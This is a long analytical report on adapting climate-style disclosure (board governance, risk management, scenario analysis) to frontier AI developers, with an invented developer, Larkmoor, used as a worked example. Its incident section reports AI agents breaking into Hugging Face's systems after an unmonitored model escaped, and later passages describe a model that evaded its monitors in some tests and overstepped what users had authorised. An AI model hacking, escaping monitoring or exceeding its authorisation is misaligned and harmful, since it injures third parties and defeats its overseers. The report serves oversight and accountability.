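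Other scores might rise. All twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, but Anthropic's new rules allow outside reviewers of its risk reports to publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. However, the rules require an outside review only when a report covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, asks for one.

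OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. The ranking of the top two, which were one percentage point apart, is therefore out of date.

### What laws and codes ask for

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. Under the TCFD headings, such a framework is mostly risk management, with some governance. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives developers a legal reason to keep commitments vague, since skipping a six-monthly model test would break a commitment that says "will" but hardly one that says "may consider".

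The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code also leads to reports on individual models, which would provide material for the metrics heading as well as risk management. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI applies the rules by considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new connections to other software raise the risk.

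New York's RAISE Act also builds on developers' safety frameworks, according to GovAI, so it fits mainly under risk management too.

The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative, is a voluntary questionnaire. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI answers a question about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It describes how more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, examined GPT-4o before its launch. The answer fits the risk management heading well, but GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the answer doesn't cover how OpenAI tested Astra. Because the questionnaire is about process, a company can reuse an old example indefinitely.

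These rules have also left developers with two sets of definitions. OpenAI wrote its governance framework for SB 53 and the European Code, and keeps for its own purposes the Preparedness Framework, in which "catastrophic risk" may mean something different. Anthropic also deals with SB 53's definition in a separate document. Anyone comparing two developers first has to check that both use the legal definition or that neither does.

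### Would more frequent reports have helped?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the attack. The following week, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all had weakened refusals of hacking requests.

Before the attack, readers would have benefited most from knowing that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. OpenAI explained on 18 August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on the training runs it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored at all.

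The table considers what four kinds of report could have told readers, assuming that an annual report comes out every March.

| Kind of report | Before the attack | News of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | How monitoring works and, if the template asked, how much it covers | March 2027, eight months later |
| For each released model | What Sol could do, but not the unreleased model | 3 September, with Astra's system card |
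| Every three to six months | Monitoring coverage, and perhaps the unreleased model | Up to six months later |
| Triggered by an incident | Nothing | Within days or weeks |

An incident report is the only quick kind of report, but it cannot warn anyone before the incident, and it depends on someone noticing. Here the victim was another company, which announced the breach itself. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have waited much longer to find out. One disclosure can also lead to others. After OpenAI's, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

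Even an annual report could have revealed the gap in monitoring if it had included the share of runs monitored. Suppose a developer carries out 1,000 training and testing runs a month in which models can use tools, and monitors 700 of them. "Monitoring coverage: 70%" takes one line, means much the same at every company, and would prompt a director or regulator to ask about the other 300. As with the British emissions figure, a company can improve this number only by taking action, although it could still cheat by running weak monitors or defining "tools" narrowly. An outside auditor could check for both.

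A good template would also make dangerous abilities trigger disclosure, so that readers learn of them before any damage occurs. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already publicly analysed. But the rule covers only risks from misalignment and automated research, so exceptional hacking skill alone would not trigger it, even though hacking was the danger in July. In August, OpenAI came closer to what such a trigger should achieve by disclosing that the unreleased Astra might reach its Critical level.

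Developers also have to test regularly, or they will have nothing new to report. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks made little or no commitment to a testing schedule. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever a model's performance had risen sixfold. Combining a schedule with a performance threshold suits AI better than a schedule alone, because a sixfold gain might take two years or two months.

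### A layer above the system cards

A TCFD report describes a company, but the decision to release a model depends on evidence about that model. Developers increasingly present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has introduced safety cases since the Hugging Face attack and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

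Such an argument doesn't fit under any of the eleven items. For Astra, the hacking ability and the test scores would go under metrics, the monitoring under risk management, and the decision to release perhaps under strategy. Readers could find all of this information and still not see why OpenAI thought a model with Critical hacking skills, which could evade its monitors in some tests, was safe enough to release. Anthropic's explanation of whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks would not fit either, since the TCFD asks only about opportunities for the company.

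The four headings would therefore work better as an addition to system cards than as a replacement for them. A short company-wide report could list every model that has crossed a threshold, the main safeguards and their coverage, serious incidents, and any test that the company changed or dropped. It could also explain why the company held a model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

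Developers can fairly object that they already write safety frameworks, compliance frameworks, system cards, model reports and questionnaire answers. Another document would be worth the trouble mainly if regulators accepted it in place of some of these. A company could also fill the new, shorter document with good news and leave the bad news in the system card. To prevent this, the template could require companies to quote the most worrying finding from each system card. For Astra, that would probably be its ability to evade monitoring.

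The short report would also need a date beside every figure. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three days in the month after the launch, and one of the changes corrected test scores that a faulty setup had distorted.

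## What should an AI developer disclose about its board?

A company's board of directors supervises its managers and can usually replace its chief executive. At an AI developer, the directors may be the last people inside the company who can stop managers from training or releasing a dangerous model. Outsiders therefore need to know whether the directors hear about a danger in time to act, and whether they have the power to do so.

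### What the two governance items cover

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (2017) published guidance with its final report, listing what companies should consider describing under its two governance items. The table summarises that list, adapted to an AI developer, and shows what a reader might still not know after a truthful answer.

| Climate guidance | Equivalent for an AI developer | What a reader might still not know |
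|---|---|---|
| How, and how often, the board or its committees hear about climate | How, and how often, they hear about test results and incidents | Whether the results arrived before the decision or after it |
| Whether they consider climate when reviewing strategy, budgets, major investments and acquisitions | Whether they consider catastrophic risk when approving a large training run or a data centre | Whether they have ever changed a plan |
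| How the board tracks progress against climate targets | How it tracks safety goals, such as monitoring every training run | What happens when the company misses one |
| Which managers or committees are responsible, and whether they report to the board | Who answers for catastrophic risk | Whether that person can stop a launch |
| How managers learn about climate issues and monitor them | How quickly a warning reaches them | Whether anyone acted on the last one |

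A company can meet several of these points by answering "yes". The Task Force did not ask for examples of decisions, such as the one described in the first chapter, when Saltmarsh Cement's board sent back a kiln plan. Saltmarsh could have disclosed only that its audit committee gets a climate paper every quarter.

The Task Force asks about executive pay under metrics and targets, but pay is also relevant here because it is easier to check than oversight. Suppose Saltmarsh's operations director can earn a bonus of $200,000, a quarter of which depends on the emissions target. The company fell short of its plan in the first year, so if the director still received the full $200,000, the target had no effect on pay.

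### Does good board disclosure go with good conduct?

Companies report on board oversight more readily than on most other items, so an investor learns little from the fact that a company has done so. An investor might look instead for a director with climate expertise, a committee responsible for climate, or pay tied to emissions. A company with all three may well cut its emissions faster than one with none, but the board might not be the cause, because a company that already intends to cut emissions is also more likely to make these arrangements.

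The research in earlier chapters doesn't settle what an AI developer should disclose about its board, because none of it tracked what boards decided. The British emissions rule, which has the best evidence that it changed companies' conduct, didn't require them to disclose anything about their boards.

A better study would compare the later emissions of companies that were forced to form a climate committee, for example by a new stock exchange rule, with those of similar companies that were not. Without such evidence, a safety committee is only a weak reason to trust an AI developer.

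### Who can stop a model today?

The next table shows who can make or block which decisions at three developers. It draws on their safety policies and, for Anthropic, on the account of its approval rules in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

| Developer | Who normally decides | What the board can do | Any other body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management, with advice from an internal safety group | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | None named |
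| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | It receives every risk report, but has to approve one only in a special case | The Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve in the same case, and can elect most of the board |
| Google DeepMind | "Corporate governance bodies" that its framework does not name | Not stated in the framework | Not stated in the framework |

Anthropic requires more signatures when the argument for a release relies heavily on other developers' models already posing much of the risk. This makes sense because every developer in a race could use that argument to excuse itself. For other releases, the two executives can go ahead without the board's approval, although the board could still replace the chief executive afterwards.

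The Anthropic trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, but it can replace the directors it elected with others who would do so. That would probably take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

Even the number of directors the trust has chosen needs a date. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer (loops, 2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant by 7 October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the tie-breaking vote held by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust had the right to choose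 a majority, but its directors could not outvote the others.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" board. That description stays true even when a seat is empty, so a more useful report would give the number of seats filled on the day of each important decision.

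The filing also gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including electing the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Outside shareholders could do little if the trust failed to act. According to Sharma, an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement in court only if it has held at least 10% of a defined set of voting shares for a year. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives Anthropic's expected value as $1.5 trillion, so a 10% holding would probably cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

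Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both, which helps their independence. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors. According to The Standard, stock exchange rules would normally keep her off it, but companies with a controlling shareholder are exempt. Anthropic counts as one because the trust, which is meant to restrain management, has power over the board.

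OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. In November, OpenAI wrote that its internal safety group "may" review decisions about a model's risk, with the committee overseeing them. Readers can't tell which decisions the committee sees before they take effect. Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI has appointed at least one director willing to say in public that its industry is doing too little.

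It is less clear who at OpenAI answers to the committee. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The TCFD's second governance item is meant to answer this sort of question. OpenAI could answer it in half a page, with a dated list of who assesses catastrophic risk and whom they report to.

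Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company that also sells advertising and cloud computing. Internal councils can advise on a model, but only Alphabet's directors have a board's legal authority over the company's managers. The governance section of a report would need to identify which decisions reach those directors, because readers could otherwise mistake a meeting of employees for independent oversight.

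### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They should also have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls do what the company intended. Finally, each company should name an independent board committee to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

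Unlike the TCFD's governance items, the accord commits companies to a particular kind of oversight. It also gives directors a source of information other than their own managers, which could matter a great deal when managers want to launch.

The reports go to the board, not the public. The committee's listed duties do not include approving or stopping a release, although a determined committee might treat a release as a problem the company has to fix. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company could hire a large team for six months and another a consultant for a week, and both could claim to have met the commitment.

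Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The signatories left open the possibility of governments later writing its measures into law.

Meta shows why the word "independent" needs a definition. Mark Zuckerberg told the White House meeting that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder, so directors on its committee could owe their seats to the person whose decisions they oversee, even if they have no other tie to the company. Meta could partly address this by disclosing who can remove a committee member and whether anyone did so during the year.

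### A model disclosure

Larkmoor AI is an invented frontier developer. Its annual report could contain this paragraph, and every word could be true:

> The Board maintains robust oversight of AI safety. Its Safety Committee meets regularly, receives updates from senior management, and considers a wide range of risks in line with our commitment to responsible innovation.

The same company, in the same year, could instead have written this:

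> Our safety committee has three directors, none of whom works for Larkmoor or owns its shares. The committee can stop any training run or release, and the chief executive cannot overrule it. The full board can, if five of its seven members agree and record their reasons before the work goes ahead, but it did not do so this year. The committee voted on two proposals to train a model and four to release one. It approved four, delayed one and refused one. In May, managers asked to release our largest model. The committee received the test results and an outside evaluator's report 12 days before it met. Testers had got past the model's refusals on biological weapons in 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%, and our limit is 2%. Managers wanted to release on time and fix the fault within a month. The committee delayed the release by six weeks, which cost us about $45 million in sales. In the second test,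 3 of 200 attempts succeeded, or 1.5%, and the committee approved the release by two votes to one. The dissenting director objected that the testers had reused the same attacks. We have ordered a test with new attacks and will publish the result by March. In September, the committee refused a training run because we could not yet monitor everything the model would do with its tools. Earlier, in February, a team had started another training run without asking the committee, which found out four days later and halted it. The manager responsible lost that year's bonus. If we had to withdraw our largest model for 90 days, we would lose about $96 million in sales, and we hold enough cash to bear that.

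The second version takes less than a page. It gives the committee's powers and the time the information arrived. The timing matters because directors who get results the night before a launch can do little except approve it. Larkmoor had also set the 2% limit in advance, so readers can see that managers asked to go ahead despite breaking it. By comparison, a company could answer the board questions in Partnership on AI's draft without describing any decisions.

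Sharma argues that boards need the authority to pause a release, the money to sustain a delay, and consequences for managers who bypass the rules. He suggests that the finance director work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. A committee with full legal power to stop a release may never use it if a delay would leave the company unable to pay for its computers. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later.

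Larkmoor would probably have to withhold some information. Publishing details of the attacks that worked would help people repeat them, and the purpose of an unannounced training run may be a trade secret. Neither concern justifies hiding the number of proposals, the votes, or how long the directors had to read the results.

### Can anyone tell whether the oversight is real?

Critics can object that board disclosure shows only structure. Two companies may have identical committees even if the directors of one ask hard questions and the directors of the other approve whatever managers propose. Formal independence doesn't guarantee hard questions either. A director with no shares and no job at the company may know too little about AI to challenge its scientists, or may like the chief executive too much to object.

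OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the objection. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The delay would be good evidence that the committee works if the directors insisted on it. But managers may have already decided and merely informed the directors, in which case the delay would be evidence only about the managers.

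A record of decisions answers part of the objection, because other people can check it later. Anyone can see when Larkmoor released its model and whether the new test appeared by March. The outside evaluator would know if the company had misreported the 7%. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and a delayed release meets that standard far better than a description of a committee.

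A record of what the directors knew would be most useful after something went wrong. If OpenAI had published what its committee knew about the gap in its monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, outsiders could now see whether the directors had accepted the gap or had never heard of it. The company might need different directors if they had accepted it, but would need to change what managers have to report if nobody had told them.

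A record of the proposals a board committee refused is limited evidence of oversight, because the company writes it. Managers could put forward a hopeless proposal so that the committee has something to refuse. A year without refusals is also hard to interpret, since managers may have learned to bring only safe proposals, or the committee may approve everything. It would help if the company also reported what managers changed before the vote because they expected the committee to object, though it could exaggerate those changes too.

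Publication could also make directors less candid. A director who expects lawyers to read the minutes after a disaster may raise doubts by telephone, or not at all. Larkmoor's report reduces this problem a little by giving the reason for the dissent without the director's name, but the committee has only three members, so colleagues and journalists could probably identify the dissenter. Waiting six months to publish the votes might help, but the public would not know how directors voted while the model is new.

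In the meantime, the external auditor in the White House accord could do some of the checking by reading the full minutes and confirming publicly that the company's summary left out nothing important. Companies already accept a similar check on their accounts. But because the accord names no common auditor, each developer can pick its own, and an auditor who found the summary misleading would have to report this about a paying client.

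## How could a developer report on capabilities it cannot predict?

A frontier developer could apply the TCFD's resilience question to its safety plan by asking whether the plan would still work if models improved more slowly than the company expects, as fast as it expects, or much faster.

Whether a developer's safety plan works can depend on how fast its models improve. Safeguards take months to build, and a model that improves quickly may need them before they are ready. Staff can investigate only so many alerts a day. A safety committee that meets every quarter may be enough for a model that improves over a year, but not for one whose abilities double between meetings. Slow progress brings problems too, because a developer that has borrowed heavily to build data centres might cut its safety staff if the models it promised investors don't appear.

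### What would the scenarios vary?

Companies build climate scenarios around quantities such as the carbon price. A developer could use these four.

| Quantity | What it adds to a scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) | When a model will reach a capability threshold | Covers mostly software work |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Whether progress could speed itself up | Nobody agrees how to count it |
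| Safeguard readiness | How many months the next safeguards still need | The company judges its own progress |
| Progress of rivals and open models | When others will have the same ability | Rivals keep their plans secret |

The share of research done by AI is especially easy to misreport. If AI writes 90% of a company's code but people choose every experiment, the company could defend almost any figure. Experts also disagree about how much automation would speed up research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among forecasters who specialise in AI and 8% among skilled general forecasters.

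Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. Once such a model can help with a cyberattack, refusals by other developers' models protect people much less. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for UK officials, includes a future in which AI progress slows but many harms are still hard to contain with security measures. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that its slow-progress scenario is safe.

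### How to measure a time horizon

The time horizon is the most developed of the four quantities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

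A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals about 12 hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 12 hours, because the test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the professionals know about as little of the background as a new employee would.

The measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes but its 80% horizon at only 26 minutes, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). The 80% figure is more useful to an employer who needs reliable work, but the 50% figure is more useful for assessing dangerous abilities, because an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success.

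On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The notice doesn't explain why, but the reason may be a shortage of tasks that the model fails. Testers need such tasks to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. If it solves nearly all the longest tasks, they have to extend the curve beyond their data.

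Suppose that a model's odds of success halve each time task length doubles, and that the longest tasks in a test are 20 that take 12 hours each. A model that solves 15 of them has odds of 3 to 1, which would fall to even odds at 36 hours, its horizon. A model that solves three more has odds of 9 to 1 and a horizon of 108 hours, three times as long.

Something similar happened with a different test, which measures how well models work without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to solving the whole test, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but Astra probably passed that mark within months.

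Estimates of the growth rate also vary. Hobbs and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

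Some of the apparent acceleration comes from better measurement. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. In March, after publishing the faster rates, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. A developer therefore has good reason to test its plan against several growth rates.

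### Would the safeguards be ready in time?

Larkmoor AI, the invented developer from the previous chapter, has a model with a 12-hour horizon. Its policy requires stronger safeguards before any model reaches 40 hours, and those safeguards will take nine months to build. These figures are illustrative, but the growth rates in the table come from the estimates above. The plateau case uses a rule from Hobbs and colleagues, in which progress stops at twice the current horizon.

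The model reaches 24 hours after one doubling and 48 after two, so it reaches 40 hours after about 1.74 doublings. If the safeguards are late, Larkmoor has to hold back its new model and loses $7.5 million a week in sales, the same rate as in its board report.

| Scenario | Model reaches 40 hours after | Safeguards | Sales lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stops at 24 hours | Never | Not needed | None |
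| Doubling every 7 months | 12.2 months | 3.2 months early | None |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.9 months | 2.1 months late | $67 million |
| Doubling every 89 days | 5.1 months | 3.9 months late | $128 million |

The plan fails in two of the three cases in which progress continues. It fails whenever the doubling time is shorter than about 5.2 months (nine months divided by 1.74). The board can use that threshold without deciding which growth rate is most likely.

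Suppose Larkmoor could spend an extra $40 million to finish in five months. If progress stopped, or if the horizon doubled every seven months, the company would have paid to finish earlier than it needed to. If the horizon doubled every four months, the spending would save $67 million. In the fastest case, it would save $128 million, but Larkmoor would finish with only two days to spare.

The last column includes only Larkmoor's losses. If the company broke its own rule and released the model on time, it would lose no sales, but other people would bear the extra risk for two to four months.

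The starting figure may also be wrong. If the true horizon is 55% higher than Larkmoor thinks, which is how much the estimate for GPT-5 rose, it is already 18.6 hours. The model would then reach 40 hours in 7.7 months even at the slowest of the three growth rates, so the safeguards would be late at all three.

The bigger problem is that Larkmoor has promised to act at 40 hours but can't reliably measure anything above 16 if it relies on METR's current tasks. A cautious company would have to treat any model above 16 hours as if it might have reached 40. At the three growth rates, Larkmoor's models would pass 16 hours in 2.9 months, 1.7 months and about five weeks. They would also pass it if progress plateaued at 24 hours. Larkmoor needs longer test tasks even more urgently than it needs faster engineers.

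### Which scenarios already exist?

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls, leaving AI able to do tasks that take people hours. In the second, it slows, and AI manages some tasks that take days. In the third, it continues, and AI can do many professional tasks that take a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The researchers gave no probabilities, but concluded from expert interviews and a literature review that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four.

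Each scenario also has a rule for the time horizon. Apart from the plateau, the doubling time grows by 30% with every doubling in one scenario, stays at seven months in another, and shrinks by 10% with every doubling in a third. The researchers call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". If it were 30%, the future in the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and if it were 3%, in 2034. They stop extending the trend at one-month tasks because they think the measure no longer works beyond that.

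Bengio and colleagues adopted the same four scenarios and gave a precedent for each. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. They found little agreement among experts about which path is most likely, and said contingency planning across several scenarios is essential.

The rule for the stalled scenario went out of date almost immediately. It started from a horizon of 137 minutes, so progress would have stopped at about 4.6 hours, or about 7 hours using the higher estimate for GPT-5. When the paper came out in February 2026, the horizon was already 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. The scenario's verbal description, which refers to tasks that take people hours, held up better than its numerical limit.

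The Government Office for Science published its own set four months later, with five scenarios based on three levels of capability. Even at the lowest level, AI completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The scenarios are for testing government policies, so they assume that the UK government does nothing new. They cover jobs, security and international cooperation as well as capability, and are given without likelihoods. *The future of AI*, by the think tank CFG, has five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an "intelligence explosion".

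Larkmoor could get a reassuring answer by choosing among these sets. Its nine-month plan succeeds in all four scenarios that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Even in the accelerated one, the model would take about 11 months to reach 40 hours, because the doubling time starts at seven months and shrinks slowly. But the plan fails at the rate METR measured for models since 2023. Larkmoor would badly mislead readers if it reported only that it had passed an official set of scenarios, including one called "Progress Accelerates".

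### Could any of them do the job of 2°C?

The 2°C limit worked as a common reference because governments had agreed on it, scientists could measure warming against it, and no company could change that warming much on its own. None of the AI sets has all three advantages.

The Government Office for Science comes closest in purpose, since it wants its scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for planning across government. But Larkmoor could not enter a description such as AI that "matches most humans at most cognitive tasks" in its table. The rules from Hobbs and colleagues would fit the table, but they need a newer starting point and faster rates. CFG took inspiration from the IPCC's socio-economic pathways, which combine stories with numbers. That combination would suit AI well, but it would not supply an agreed limit.

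In a more modest approach, an independent body could publish a starting horizon and four growth rates twice a year, and every developer could test its safety plan against them. Bank supervisors do something similar in stress tests, where they give every bank the same hypothetical recession. Nobody has to believe the recession is likely, and readers can compare the results. Each developer would then add scenarios for its own weak points.

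Because every developer would use the same rates, an error in them would mislead all developers at once. The central banks' damage estimates carry the same risk. Including a rate well above any measured so far would limit the harm. The body would also need a separate measure for each danger, because horizons vary greatly between fields. Hobbs and colleagues report that horizons double every four months for using a computer but every 20 months for driving a car, and neither figure measures how well a model can help someone make a pathogen.

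### What the European Code already requires

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already have to produce some of these forecasts. They must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability much like capability thresholds. For each danger with such tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it may use forecasts made with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

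The Code requires developers to look ahead in several other ways. At least once a year, they must check whether their safety frameworks suit the models they expect to build and use over the next 12 months. Their report on each model must outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards they plan. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

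The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Larkmoor's margin should therefore account for its possible error of 55%.

Developers must describe the safeguards each tier would require, but the Code does not require them to say how long those safeguards would take to build. A regulator might therefore learn that Larkmoor expects to reach its threshold in seven months, but not that the safeguards will take nine months to build. A one-line estimate of the build time would give the regulator that information.

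The public may learn less than the regulator. Developers give the EU's AI Office the full framework but publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and a company could well argue that its estimated date for reaching the next tier is commercially sensitive. METR's (2025) sample framework, based mainly on the Code, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" that developers can use as a model.

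Outside the Code, developers have tied their commitments to thresholds more than to dates. In August 2026, only a month before the launch, OpenAI publicly warned that Astra might reach its Critical level. Outsiders who needed nine months to prepare would have had to get that warning much earlier.

### What Larkmoor could publish

A resilience disclosure based on the table might read like this:

> Our best model has a horizon of 12 hours, meaning it can complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Before any model reaches 40 hours, we must have better protection against theft and monitor everything the model does with its tools. These safeguards will take nine months to finish. If the horizon doubles every seven months, we will finish three months early. If it doubles every four months, we will be two months late, and if it doubles every 89 days, four months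 late. If it stops at 24 hours, we will not need the new safeguards. The plan fails at any doubling time shorter than about five months. Recent estimates are shorter than that, so we do not consider the plan resilient. The board has approved an extra $40 million to finish in five months, which is barely fast enough in our fastest scenario. If we are late, we will stop training any model that reaches 40 hours and will not use it, even inside the company. Our safety committee will meet every month instead of every quarter. Our twelve investigators can handle 300 alerts a day. We expect 400 a day by the time a model reaches 40 hours, so we are hiring six more people. We cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Until we have longer test tasks, we will treat any model above 16 hours as if it had reached 40. That could happen within five weeks, and we may have to pause training while we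 write the tasks. In six months we will report how fast the horizon grew.

Larkmoor admits that its original plan would probably have failed. A cautious lawyer might cut that admission first, but without it readers could not tell why the board spent the $40 million. The Code offers some protection for such statements, because its signatories recognise that what they tell the AI Office about future developments may change. A public report would need similar protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong.

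### How far does the comparison with climate hold?

Critics can object that scientists understand how emissions warm the planet, while nobody has an agreed model of how AI improves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of change. Researchers have found that models tend to improve predictably with more computing power, but Bengio and colleagues stress that this is a pattern in past data and could break down. Some abilities also appear suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

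Larkmoor's break-even figure of 5.2 months partly answers this objection, because it doesn't depend on any theory of progress. It does assume smooth growth, though, and a sudden jump would make the whole table useless. A short narrative can cover that case:

> A small change to our training method lets a model find and correct its own mistakes on long projects. In a single release, its horizon goes from 12 hours to more than we can measure. Two weeks later, a rival publishes a similar model that anyone can download, and our managers argue that holding ours back no longer protects anybody.

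The story covers two issues that the table does not. Larkmoor would need a secure place to keep a model that suddenly became dangerous, and it could prepare one now. It should also decide in advance whether a rival's release would change its own rule, because managers will find it hard to think clearly about this during a race.

Developers also influence the trajectory they report on. Saltmarsh Cement cannot set the carbon price, but Larkmoor decides how large a model to train and when, so its forecast is partly a plan. Larkmoor may exaggerate its progress to attract investors or play it down to avoid attention from regulators. A good disclosure would separate the training runs Larkmoor has chosen from events it cannot control, such as a rival's release. A developer's influence also has an advantage, because it can delay its next model if its safeguards are late.

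Fellside Glass could plan its furnaces over 20 years, but AI develops so quickly that an annual scenario exercise would be out of date long before the next one. With doubling every 89 days, a model that starts the year at 12 hours would end it at about 206 hours.

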